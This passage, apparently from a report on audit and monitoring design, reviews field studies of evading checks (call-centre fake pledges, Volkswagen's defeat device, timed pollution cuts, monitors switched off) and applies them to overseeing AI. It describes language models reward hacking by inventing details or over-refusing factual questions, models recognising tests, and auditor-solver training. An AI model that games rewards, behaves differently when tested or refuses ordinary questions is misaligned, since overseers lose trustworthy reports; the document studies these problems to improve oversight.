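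In June 1994 the company cut the call-back rate from 10% to 5% at 12 of the centres. It raised the rate to 25% at the other four, but told staff and their supervisors there about only as many false pledges as it would have found at a rate of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Neither the staff nor the supervisors knew about the experiment. The company therefore learned more about false pledges at these four centres than before, while most of the staff there had reason to think it was learning less.

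A call-back cannot always show whether an employee invented a pledge or the donor changed her mind. The company treated a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said she had only wanted information. It did not count donors who admitted pledging and then cancelled. The table shows the suspicious pledges of 156 employees in the first two weeks. The employees could not have noticed the change until the end of the first week, when they received their results.

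| Call-back rate that staff could infer | Employees | Suspicious pledges, week 1 | Suspicious pledges, week 2 | Employees whose number rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 (33%) |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 (22%) |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 (10%) |
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 (41%) |

False pledges rose by half at the centre where staff heard about none of them. At the other three centres combined, they rose only from 90 to 93. Cancelled pledges fell at the first centre over the same two weeks, which makes it less likely that donors had become less reliable.

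But employees at that centre already averaged about two suspicious pledges each in the first week, against 0.8 elsewhere, before they could have known that anything had changed. At the centre with no change in feedback, a third of the employees also made more suspicious pledges in the second week. With four centres and two weeks, a difference between the centres could easily be mistaken for an effect of the feedback.

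Nagin and colleagues therefore used the whole 14 weeks, during which the company changed the rates again. For instance, the zero-feedback centre went up to 10%, and the one at 2% went down to zero. They found that each suspicious pledge an employee got away with was followed by about 0.7 or 0.8 more the next week. This estimate uses only the differences in feedback that the company created, so it does not simply reflect that people who invent pledges one week tend to do so the next. A direct comparison of the first two weeks, which does not rule this out, gives 1.3.

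The effect was not proportional to the rate. At the four centres, a week without feedback raised suspicious pledges by about three per 100 verified ones compared with a week at 25%, a large increase given that the average was about two per 100. Feedback at 2%, 5% or 10% raised them by less than one per 100. This suggests that the step from some feedback to none matters most, and Nagin and colleagues mention psychological research showing that people overrate small risks but recognise when a risk is zero. The pattern is less clear when the other 12 centres are included, because the estimated increase at 5% is then almost two per 100, much more than at 2%.

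Staff worked out the change quickly. Nagin and colleagues estimate that when the company calls back 10% of pledges, an employee who invents four pledges a week has a 25% chance of hearing about no suspicious ones in a given week, so one such week would not surprise him. The chance that three such employees would all hear of none in the same week is less than one in 50. If they compared notes and found that this had happened, they could reasonably conclude that nobody was checking.

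Most employees did not take advantage. At the zero-feedback centre, 23 of the 39 made no more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. In the later weeks of the experiment, the typical employee made almost none, while those near the top of the range made between three and ten a week. Cheating seems to have raised earnings slightly, since each suspicious pledge in the week before staff could react was associated with about $41 more in monthly earnings, or roughly 5%.

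Employees' opinions of the company help to predict who responded. At the start of the experiment, Nagin and colleagues asked employees whether the company cared about its staff, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week was followed by 1.6 in the second among employees with below-average opinions, and by 0.9 among those with better opinions. Fair treatment may make people reluctant to cheat, but people inclined to cheat may also think badly of their employers, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

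Employees who thought it would be hard to find a similar job responded more strongly than the others (1.3 against 0.7). This result, too, went against the theory, under which they should have been more careful because they had more to lose from dismissal. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these employees expected trouble finding work because they had trouble controlling their impulses, which would also explain the cheating.

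Even employees who liked the company invented more pledges when they got away with it. The experiment therefore showed no sign that close monitoring backfires by making employees think their manager expects them to cheat, as some management scholars worry it can. But the company reduced feedback in secret, and employees can hardly feel trusted because of an unannounced change, so the experiment could not show whether openly relaxing the checks would have improved anyone's behaviour.

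### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Government auditors often find it harder to penalise what they find than the telephone company did, since it could deduct a false pledge from the next pay packet. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan, and a typical village received about $8,800. Local officials could steal some of it by billing for gravel that never arrived or for the wages of villagers who had worked unpaid.

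The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, Olken had all study villages told before building began that the agency would certainly audit them. The agency first audited one village per subdistrict, which showed that the threat was real. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material the village had used. Others on the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with the cost the village reported. Because some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, he also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

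On average, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, and 19.2% in villages that expected one. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if audits had no effect. When Olken compared only villages within the same district and programme year, the estimated reduction fell to 4.8 percentage points and could more easily have arisen by chance. Both methods give a reduction of about nine points when the culverts and retaining walls that villages built alongside the roads are included. The estimates of how much spending was missing are less certain than the estimates of the reduction, because they depend on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

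The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that the auditors visited during construction had no less money missing than villages still waiting for their only audit when the engineers came. They should have had less missing if the improvement had come from auditors correcting faults on the spot.

Officials who were certain of an audit still lost or stole almost a fifth of the money because the experiment did not change q or F in the deterrence condition p × q × F ≥ g. It only raised p to 1. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the expense ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked some receipts. Missing receipts are suspicious but do not prove theft.

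The auditors do not appear to have taken bribes to overlook problems. Villages that they marked higher for administration also had less money missing, according to Olken's engineers. But the auditors' marks for the physical quality of the road were not clearly related to the missing money, perhaps because an auditor can see that a finished road is smooth but may not be able to tell how deep the gravel goes.

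Officials also had fairly little to fear, since prosecutions were rare and the more likely penalties were returning the money in public or losing an election. In audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years, the missing share was only about 6%. Olken did not randomize election dates, so these villages may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that audits work better when somebody can act on them.

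Some of the misconduct may have moved to hiring. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not whether the workers were related to the people in charge. About 30% of the households surveyed had someone with a paid job on the project. Audits raised the chance of having such a job by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 for relatives of the project's head. If honest managers expecting an audit were hiring relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they should also have favored people with many social ties in the village, but Olken found no such effect. Relatives also tended to get the better-paid jobs. Olken treats these results as suggestive evidence that nepotism replaced some of the theft.

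Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. In some villages, his team handed out several hundred invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost.

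The villagers had information about the materials, and their suspicions were, if anything, more accurate there than for wages. Olken's explanation is that a worker can recover stolen wages by complaining, while a complaint about thin gravel benefits the whole village and may make enemies for the person who raises it. In Yang and colleagues' model of user audits, how easily users can get information determines how much they detect, but on Java the villagers' own stake in a complaint seems to have mattered more.

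Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when someone independent handed them out. When schools sent the forms home with children, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, although not all of these estimates are statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing, probably because the heads gave the forms to their supporters.

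Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but he tested only 4% and 100%.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in many industries the inspected firm hires its own auditor, who may lose a client by reporting a violation. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times and measures what comes out of the pipes and chimneys.

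Under the rules, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit would have cost most of them considerably more. The estimate for a textile plant was about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

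The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. A random half stayed in the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues and the state's pollution regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
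- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Duflo and colleagues call the repeated readings "backchecks". Even at a backcheck rate of 20%, an auditor who makes three visits to each of five plants and falsifies the readings every time has about a 96% chance of being backchecked at least once.

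Under the old system, 29% of the readings auditors reported were within the legal limit when the backcheck showed that the plant was over it. Many reported values were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have turned on their filters for the day. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than a surprise visitor, which might explain some of the gap between the two readings. But plants in the reformed system also knew the date, and most of the gap disappeared there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed one, so the difference came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

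The reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, its pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. The threat of penalties was credible because, in the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants at least once.

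The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself further improved reports. But the bonus began in the second year for everyone, so the comparison was not randomised, and auditors could also have become more careful after a year of backchecks.

The parts probably depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, and occasional backchecks may not outweigh that benefit. If outsiders assign the auditor but nobody repeats the readings, the plant can still offer a bribe. A low fixed fee would tempt auditors to skip the measurements, no matter who assigned the auditor. The higher fee by itself probably did not reward honesty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly raised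 an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the new fee raised its income by only 21,000.

### From call centres and factories to AI companies

In these experiments, people broke rules less when they expected worse consequences, but a good deal of rule-breaking remained. The field experiments did not test the penalty paradox, because the company and the researchers fixed the rate of checking in advance, so no inspector could check less when violations became rare. Only the laboratory subjects could do that, and they cut back much less than the theory predicts.

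The call-centre result carries over most directly, because large AI companies and their customers also employ people whose decisions can be sampled. A company could read a quarter of the refunds its staff approve and still deter nobody if it never tells them what it finds. Staff should hear about errors soon, while they can still connect the check with what they did. But if the company relied on the same few kinds of finding, staff would also learn which violations the reviewers never notice.

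Auditors of the village roads could check documents more easily than the work itself. A large AI company has lawyers and compliance staff, so its paperwork will probably be in better order than a Javanese village's, and an auditor may find even less than the road auditors did. The equivalent of digging a hole in the road would be for outsiders to rerun a random sample of the company's safety tests on the same model. They would need access to the model and tests whose results two teams can compare. Nobody can yet repeat a judgment such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" the way an engineering college repeats a chimney reading.

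Gujarat's method of assigning auditors also relied on local conditions. More than 30 audit firms took part each year, and most could measure smoke or waste water at most plants. If only two or three firms can evaluate an advanced model, choosing among them at random gives less protection, especially if each hopes to sell the company other services. Honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator could shut plants down. An accurate audit of an AI company may change very little if it goes to a body with no such power.

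It is also less clear whom a penalty would deter in a large company. The call-centre employee lost her own bonus, and the village head might lose his own election. But a manager who skips a safety test may have changed jobs by the time the company is fined, and the shareholders pay the fine. The plants in Gujarat were companies too, but small or medium-sized ones with less than about $2 million invested, where the person who decides on the filters is probably close to the person who pays the fine.

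All of these experiments studied violations common enough to count. Researchers can learn a good deal about ordinary cheating from a seven-day sample of pledges or ten holes in a road, but they would have almost nothing to compare if a company took one very dangerous risk every few years. There are also too few leading developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat, since a simple comparison needs about 350 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. A developer with thousands of business customers could still run such a trial by randomly assigning them different review rates and then checking the same share of each customer's logs to see who had kept their promises.

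## Observation of firms and hospitals under part-time monitoring

Where nobody can run such a trial, researchers can sometimes use an existing schedule of checks instead. If an authority checks on only some days and someone else measures what happens every day, a difference between checked and unchecked days may show how people respond to the checks. Such data cover real firms and governments over many years, but researchers have to rule out other reasons for the difference.

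### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air, and more than 1,200 monitoring sites show whether each county meets the limits. Most particle monitors need someone to collect a filter by hand and send it to a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites sample only every sixth day. EPA estimates that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. EPA publishes all of the next year's sampling dates on its website, where polluters can see them.

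Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure air pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, in squares ten kilometres across. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution hardly differed among the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

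Few other causes of pollution follow a six-day cycle. Weekend traffic would not produce one, because over any 42 days the sampling date falls once on each day of the week. Zou also looked for the cycle at monitoring sites that sampled every day and at sites that had closed, where nobody had a reason to pollute less on the dates in the six-day schedule.

| Sites | Pollution on unmonitored dates compared with monitored dates |
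|---|---|
| Sampling every sixth day | 1.6% higher |
| Sampling every third day | 0.3% higher (could be chance) |
| Sampling every day (dates from the six-day calendar) | 0.2% higher (could be chance) |
| 490 six-day sites that later closed, before closing | 2.1% higher |
| The same 490 sites after closing | 0.1% lower (could be chance) |

The closed sites are the most convincing comparison, because the gap disappeared in the same places after the sites closed, even though the six-day cycle continued. The estimate for daily sites is too imprecise to exclude a gap of 1.6%. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 sites that measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule but with no legal limit to meet. This suggests that people were responding to the penalties tied to the readings.

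After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose by about 2% on the former sampling days, and any change on the other days was too small to distinguish from chance. Apparently, someone had been holding pollution down on sampling days rather than letting it rise on the other five days.

The gap averaged 1.6%, which would rarely matter, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above EPA's annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found no gap when pollution had been far below the limit. If a 7% gap held all the time, a county whose air averaged 16 micrograms on unmonitored days would record just under 15 on monitored days and appear to comply.

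### Who reduced the pollution

The EPA judges whole counties rather than single factories. In a county that fails, new factories must use the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the local government can eventually lose federal approval for almost any highway project. Local governments also know when a reading matters most, because they see last month's results and forecast tomorrow's air. Factories usually have neither the results nor the forecasts, and where there are many factories, they would struggle to coordinate a cut in emissions.

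Zou could directly observe one relevant decision by local governments. When they expect unhealthy air, they can declare an "Action Day" and ask residents to drive less and save energy. In records of 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013, governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day than on another day. Traffic falls by 1.5% to 3% when a warning is in force, but there were only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, far too few to explain the average gap. The extra warnings suggest that some governments took the sampling schedule into account, but they don't show whether officials also asked factories to cut back.

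Counties with the largest gaps tended to have many jobs in wood-product manufacturing or mining. Wood plants run at about 60% of their capacity, the lowest rate among the polluting manufacturers Zou examined, so a plant could probably move a day's work without losing output. Coal-fired power plants emit more particles but often run around the clock, and slowing down every sixth day would cost them a lot. If wood plants moved work to other days, the shift might not show up in Zou's data, because a 2% cut on one day, spread over the other five, would raise each by less than half a percent.

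This fits the window dressing that Varas and colleagues' model predicts, in an extreme form. Their firm had to start taking care months before an inspection because quality changed slowly, while a polluter can wait until the sampling day. Still, the average gap was small, so most sources of pollution either could not respond or did not bother.

Randomizing the sampling dates may not solve the problem, because the local governments that may be coordinating the cuts could learn the dates early, and filter sampling needs too much fieldwork to be arranged at very short notice. Zou considers frequent sampling and continuous automatic monitoring more promising, since the gap was close to zero at sites that sampled every third day.

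### Monitors that go offline

The agencies that run air monitors can also make recorded pollution look lower without reducing pollution. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days. An air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded no data for 13 days spanning the resulting traffic jams, its longest gap in a decade. EPA blamed faulty equipment, and the gap did begin three days before the lanes closed.

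Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* whether this monitor usually missed days when officials expected bad air. States can typically miss up to 25% of a monitor's scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also makes the pollution forecasts.

The firehouse monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of days. Around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, the rate fell to about 59% on the day of the alert and the day before. It averaged 10 percentage points below normal over the week around an alert. To see how often chance would produce such a drop, Mu and colleagues drew 21 random dates 5,000 times and measured the change around each set. Only 1.4% of the sets showed a change as large.

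Mu and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. About 160 showed a statistically significant change around alerts. Chance alone would produce about 70, so perhaps four in ten of the flagged monitors are false alarms. The researchers call the flagged monitors "interesting" and do not treat the result as proof of wrongdoing.

Other patterns make chance a poor explanation for all the flagged monitors. The excess flagged monitors were ones that recorded less around alerts, whereas chance would produce as many that recorded more. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, and in the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that had broken the federal limits were also more likely to be flagged than others in the same state.

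Mu and colleagues estimated the missing particle readings from nearby monitors and, separately, from an atmospheric model. Both methods indicated that the flagged monitors had missed more very polluted days than their recorded readings suggested. About 23% of the missed days would have been above 15 micrograms. At the other monitors, the missed days looked similar to the recorded ones.

EPA officials said that staff may take a monitor offline for maintenance to prepare it for expected pollution. This innocent explanation would account for gaps that begin before an alert. But staff would presumably finish before the bad air arrived, and the firehouse monitor was just as likely to be off on the day of the alert.

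Whatever the reason, the record makes the air look cleaner than it was, and a regulator can correct for that without deciding who is to blame. The EPA's Acid Rain Program requires power plants to measure their emissions continuously. If a plant captures less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the programme fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours, so the plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor. The developer in the refund example could similarly count every batch with a missing log as having no approvals.

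### A car that recognised its test

A regulator that runs the test and keeps the results can still learn very little if the product behaves differently during the test. In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Standard conditions make the results for different cars comparable, but they also let a manufacturer know in advance what the engine's computer will register, such as the exact sequence of speeds and a steering wheel that hardly moves. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, traces the opportunity for cheating to this standardisation and to regulators measuring only tailpipe emissions.

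Software that cheats on emissions tests can be very simple. Researchers found that the Fiat 500X's emission controls ran for only the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many tests take.

Volkswagen used more elaborate software, known as a "defeat device", in about 590,000 US diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The reason to switch the controls off is that they can reduce a diesel car's performance or fuel efficiency, as UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains.

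The first evidence came from outside the regulators. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured what Volkswagen's diesels emitted in ordinary use. Traffic, bends and hills do not follow the laboratory's pattern, so the software left the cars in their normal mode. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation for the high emissions, which did not prove cheating because a car without such software can also pollute more on a steep hill than on rollers. In September 2015, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings only for certification tests.

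Raising the review rate p with more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the recognition rate q in the deterrence condition was close to zero. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* notes that the regulators had also relied on manufacturers to declare any device that changes how the emission controls work, and that Volkswagen had left this one off its list.

A less predictable test worked quickly. On 25 September 2015, both regulators told manufacturers that they would start screening for defeat devices. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in a letter that by 2 November the new tests had found evidence of one in the larger 3.0-litre diesels as well. Later that month, Volkswagen told EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device.

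Outsiders still find such software hard to identify because it is a small part of a very complex program. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* therefore proposes a seven-step method that relies on testing the vehicle. Overseers have a similar problem with AI models that recognise tests, which the next section covers.

### Workplace inspections in California

Some inspections change behaviour long after the inspector has left. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence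 that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because the firms' own safety logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and tell firms to keep better ones, so an inspected firm can appear to become more dangerous. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

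Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms at random, but the comparison was not a full experiment. Levine and colleagues did not have the list Cal/OSHA drew from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, a Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate.

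Between 2001 and 2010, the federal regulator used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the inspected workplaces had about 4% fewer serious injuries over four years, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published analysis of the programme, puts the reduction at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. The 4% estimate may be lower partly because it doesn't account for the 24% of unselected workplaces that inspectors visited within three years anyway.

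Both studies compare workplaces that had a similar chance of being inspected. They therefore measure the effect of an inspection after it happens, but can't show how much the threat of inspection had already made every workplace safer.

### Hospitals in the week of a visit

Unannounced hospital inspections had a much shorter effect. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends surveyors to observe each hospital for a week every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older and disabled Medicare patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

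Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 800 admissions, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that size. Shuffling the survey dates at random produced a drop this large less than 1% of the time. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

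Hospitals admitted similar numbers of people with similar illnesses during accreditation surveys, so turning patients away does not explain the lower death rate. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections, deaths from cardiac arrest or the other safety measures they examined. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* acknowledges that nobody knows which change in behaviour saved the patients. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena calls a visit "an enormous fire drill" and says the distraction could just as well have made care worse.

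The hospitals' improvement ended with the visit, whereas the one in California lasted for years. A likely reason is that a factory can satisfy an inspector by fitting a machine with a guard that stays in place, while hospital staff have to make the effort to be more attentive every day.

### When to expect window dressing

The hospitals didn't know the date in advance, but they still behaved differently once the surveyors arrived. Volkswagen's software could also detect a test without advance notice. A surprise visit keeps people from preparing, but not from changing what they do while the inspector is there. To avoid this problem, an overseer has to look at traces from before the visit or, like the satellite, measure without any sign that a measurement is under way.

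Window dressing also depends on how easily a firm can change its behaviour and change it back. Once Volkswagen had written its software, switching between test and road settings cost nothing, and emissions were far higher on the road than in the test. A wood plant with spare capacity can respond to a sampling date at lower cost than a power station. Few firms would take the guards off their machines as soon as the inspector had gone, since refitting them would cost money and someone could be injured before then.

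A party that controls the record can also leave out bad days, without changing its behaviour at all. Its records can make good behaviour look bad too, as when inspected firms start to log injuries they used to ignore.

An operator of an AI system could probably do all of this. It may know the date of an audit, can change the system's settings in minutes and usually keeps the logs. To test for window dressing, a developer needs a second source that the operator doesn't control, such as the bank's list of refunds. The developer can then compare the days it reviewed with the days it didn't. It would need a great many records to detect a small difference. Zou's estimate of the 1.6% gap used about 685,000 observations, although a busy refund system could produce that many in a month.

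The developer could not infer intent from even a clear gap. Hospital staff who take more care under observation are probably not trying to deceive anybody, and an official who issues a warning on a sampling day may sincerely want people to drive less. Zou's averages can't identify any individual factory or official that timed its actions to the sampling schedule. In Volkswagen's case, the road measurements only raised the question of intent. The company's admission settled it, along with its 2017 agreement to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

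An overseer can review more often or fill in missing readings without establishing intent, but punishment requires more certainty. If the EPA had fined the agency responsible for each monitor that Mu and colleagues flagged, perhaps four in ten fines would have been for chance patterns.

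## Experiments with AI models and with people who delegate to them

Volkswagen's engineers decided how their software would act during a test, but most of a language model's behaviour comes from training. Checks can influence that behaviour both in training and in use. During training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the program checks some answers and marks down the bad ones, the model will produce fewer bad answers, whether or not anything in the model represents the chance of a check. Once the model is in use, it may read in its instructions that someone will review its work, and may write out reasoning about that before it acts.

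This difference matters when setting a review rate. A retailer's manager who hears that the developer now reads 10% of refund logs instead of 1% may soon stop cutting corners. A model that has finished training will keep behaving as before unless the developer uses the reviews to train it further or someone tells it the new rate.

### Rare and frequent audits during training

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The predictions are imperfect, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two reward models, neither of which could verify facts.

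One reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Language models trained on it invented details in response to 97–100% of questions about studies, towns and other things that do not exist, compared with 83–95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on it invented details in response to only 17–30% of those questions, but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. This resembles the employee who neglects odd cases because her bonus depends on the refund queue, although training can have this effect even if the language model is unaware of the reward.

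Wang and colleagues then added audits to the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two larger reward models supplied a more careful score for a random share of its answers. An unaudited answer kept its usual score, while an audited one received

careful score − F × (usual score − careful score − tolerance)

where the fine, the part after the minus sign, applies only if the usual score exceeds the careful one by more than the tolerance. Suppose an answer's usual score is 2, its careful score is 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. With F = 5 the fine is 2.5, and with F = 50 it is 25. If the program audits 20% of answers at the lower fine or 2% at the higher one, the average fine is 0.5 either way.

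The careful score was now part of the training, so it was no longer an independent measure of quality. Separate AI judges instead compared the model's answers with those it gave before this training.

| Answers audited | F | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% |
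| 5% at random | 0 (careful score only) | 68.0% |
| 8.2%, selected by a rule | 20 | 73.1% |

The rare, heavy fines barely improved on no audits at all, although Becker's argument implies that the three random audits with fines should deter equally, because the audit rate times F is the same in each. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% rate audited about ten of them, and a few very large fines dominated the adjustment to the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a person, or a model that reasons about risk, would weigh a small chance of a large penalty.

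More frequent audits also gave the model more information, because they replaced more of the usual scores with careful ones. The run without fines suggests that this explains only part of the improvement at the 5% audit rate. Wang and colleagues did not make the same comparison at 20%, where careful scores replaced four times as many of the usual ones.

The rule in the last row audited an answer when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount. Wang and colleagues set it to select 5% of answers, but it selected 8.2% as disagreements grew during training. Each audit helped about as much as one chosen at random. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, as payments might if an operator kept them under a $500 threshold. The excess was 0.1% under random audits, and the difference could be due to chance.

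### Training a solver and an auditor together

The audit rates in that experiment were fixed. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the auditor as well, which recreates the inspection game during training. One language model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a closer check.

In their theoretical model, the solver earns r_A for a good answer or one that escapes an audit, and r_M if an audit exposes a bad one. A bad answer also brings an advantage Ω, because ordinary training can favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a bad answer, and pays r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every audit. In equilibrium,

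chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

chance of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

If Ω is 0.5, r_A is 1 and r_M is −1, the auditor checks 25% of answers at equilibrium. If r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.5 and r_audit is 0.1, 60% of answers are good. Lowering r_M to −4 makes the solver's penalty harsher, and bad answers become rarer at first. Audits then catch less, so training makes the auditor check less often. At the new equilibrium, the auditor checks 10% of answers, and 60% of all answers are still good. Doubling r_catch, the auditor's reward for a catch, raises the share of good answers to 76%.

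Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is Tsebelis's penalty paradox. They add that models in training may never settle at the equilibrium, because gradual learning can circle around it. A human overseer would most like to get good answers without any audits, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because a solver that faces no audits drifts back towards bad answers. Since models adapt slowly, however, changing the rewards at the right moments might keep them near that outcome.

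Agarwal and colleagues therefore wrote eight sets of rewards, some harsher on the solver's errors and others more generous to the auditor, and let a program switch between them. After each round of training, the program measured how well the pair served a human overseer. A correct answer that the auditor accepted scored 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The program favoured sets that had scored well but kept trying the others, a method known as Thompson sampling.

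They tested this on programming problems, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder for both roles. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses to 200 problems held back from training were wrong answers. Training with changing rewards reduced this share to 28.6%. The share was 59.8% and 60.8% after two runs with fixed rewards, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone, so changing rewards produced 52% fewer wrong answers than the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection, the solver gave wrong answers to 57% after training with changing rewards and 84% after training with simple fixed rewards, a reduction of 32%.

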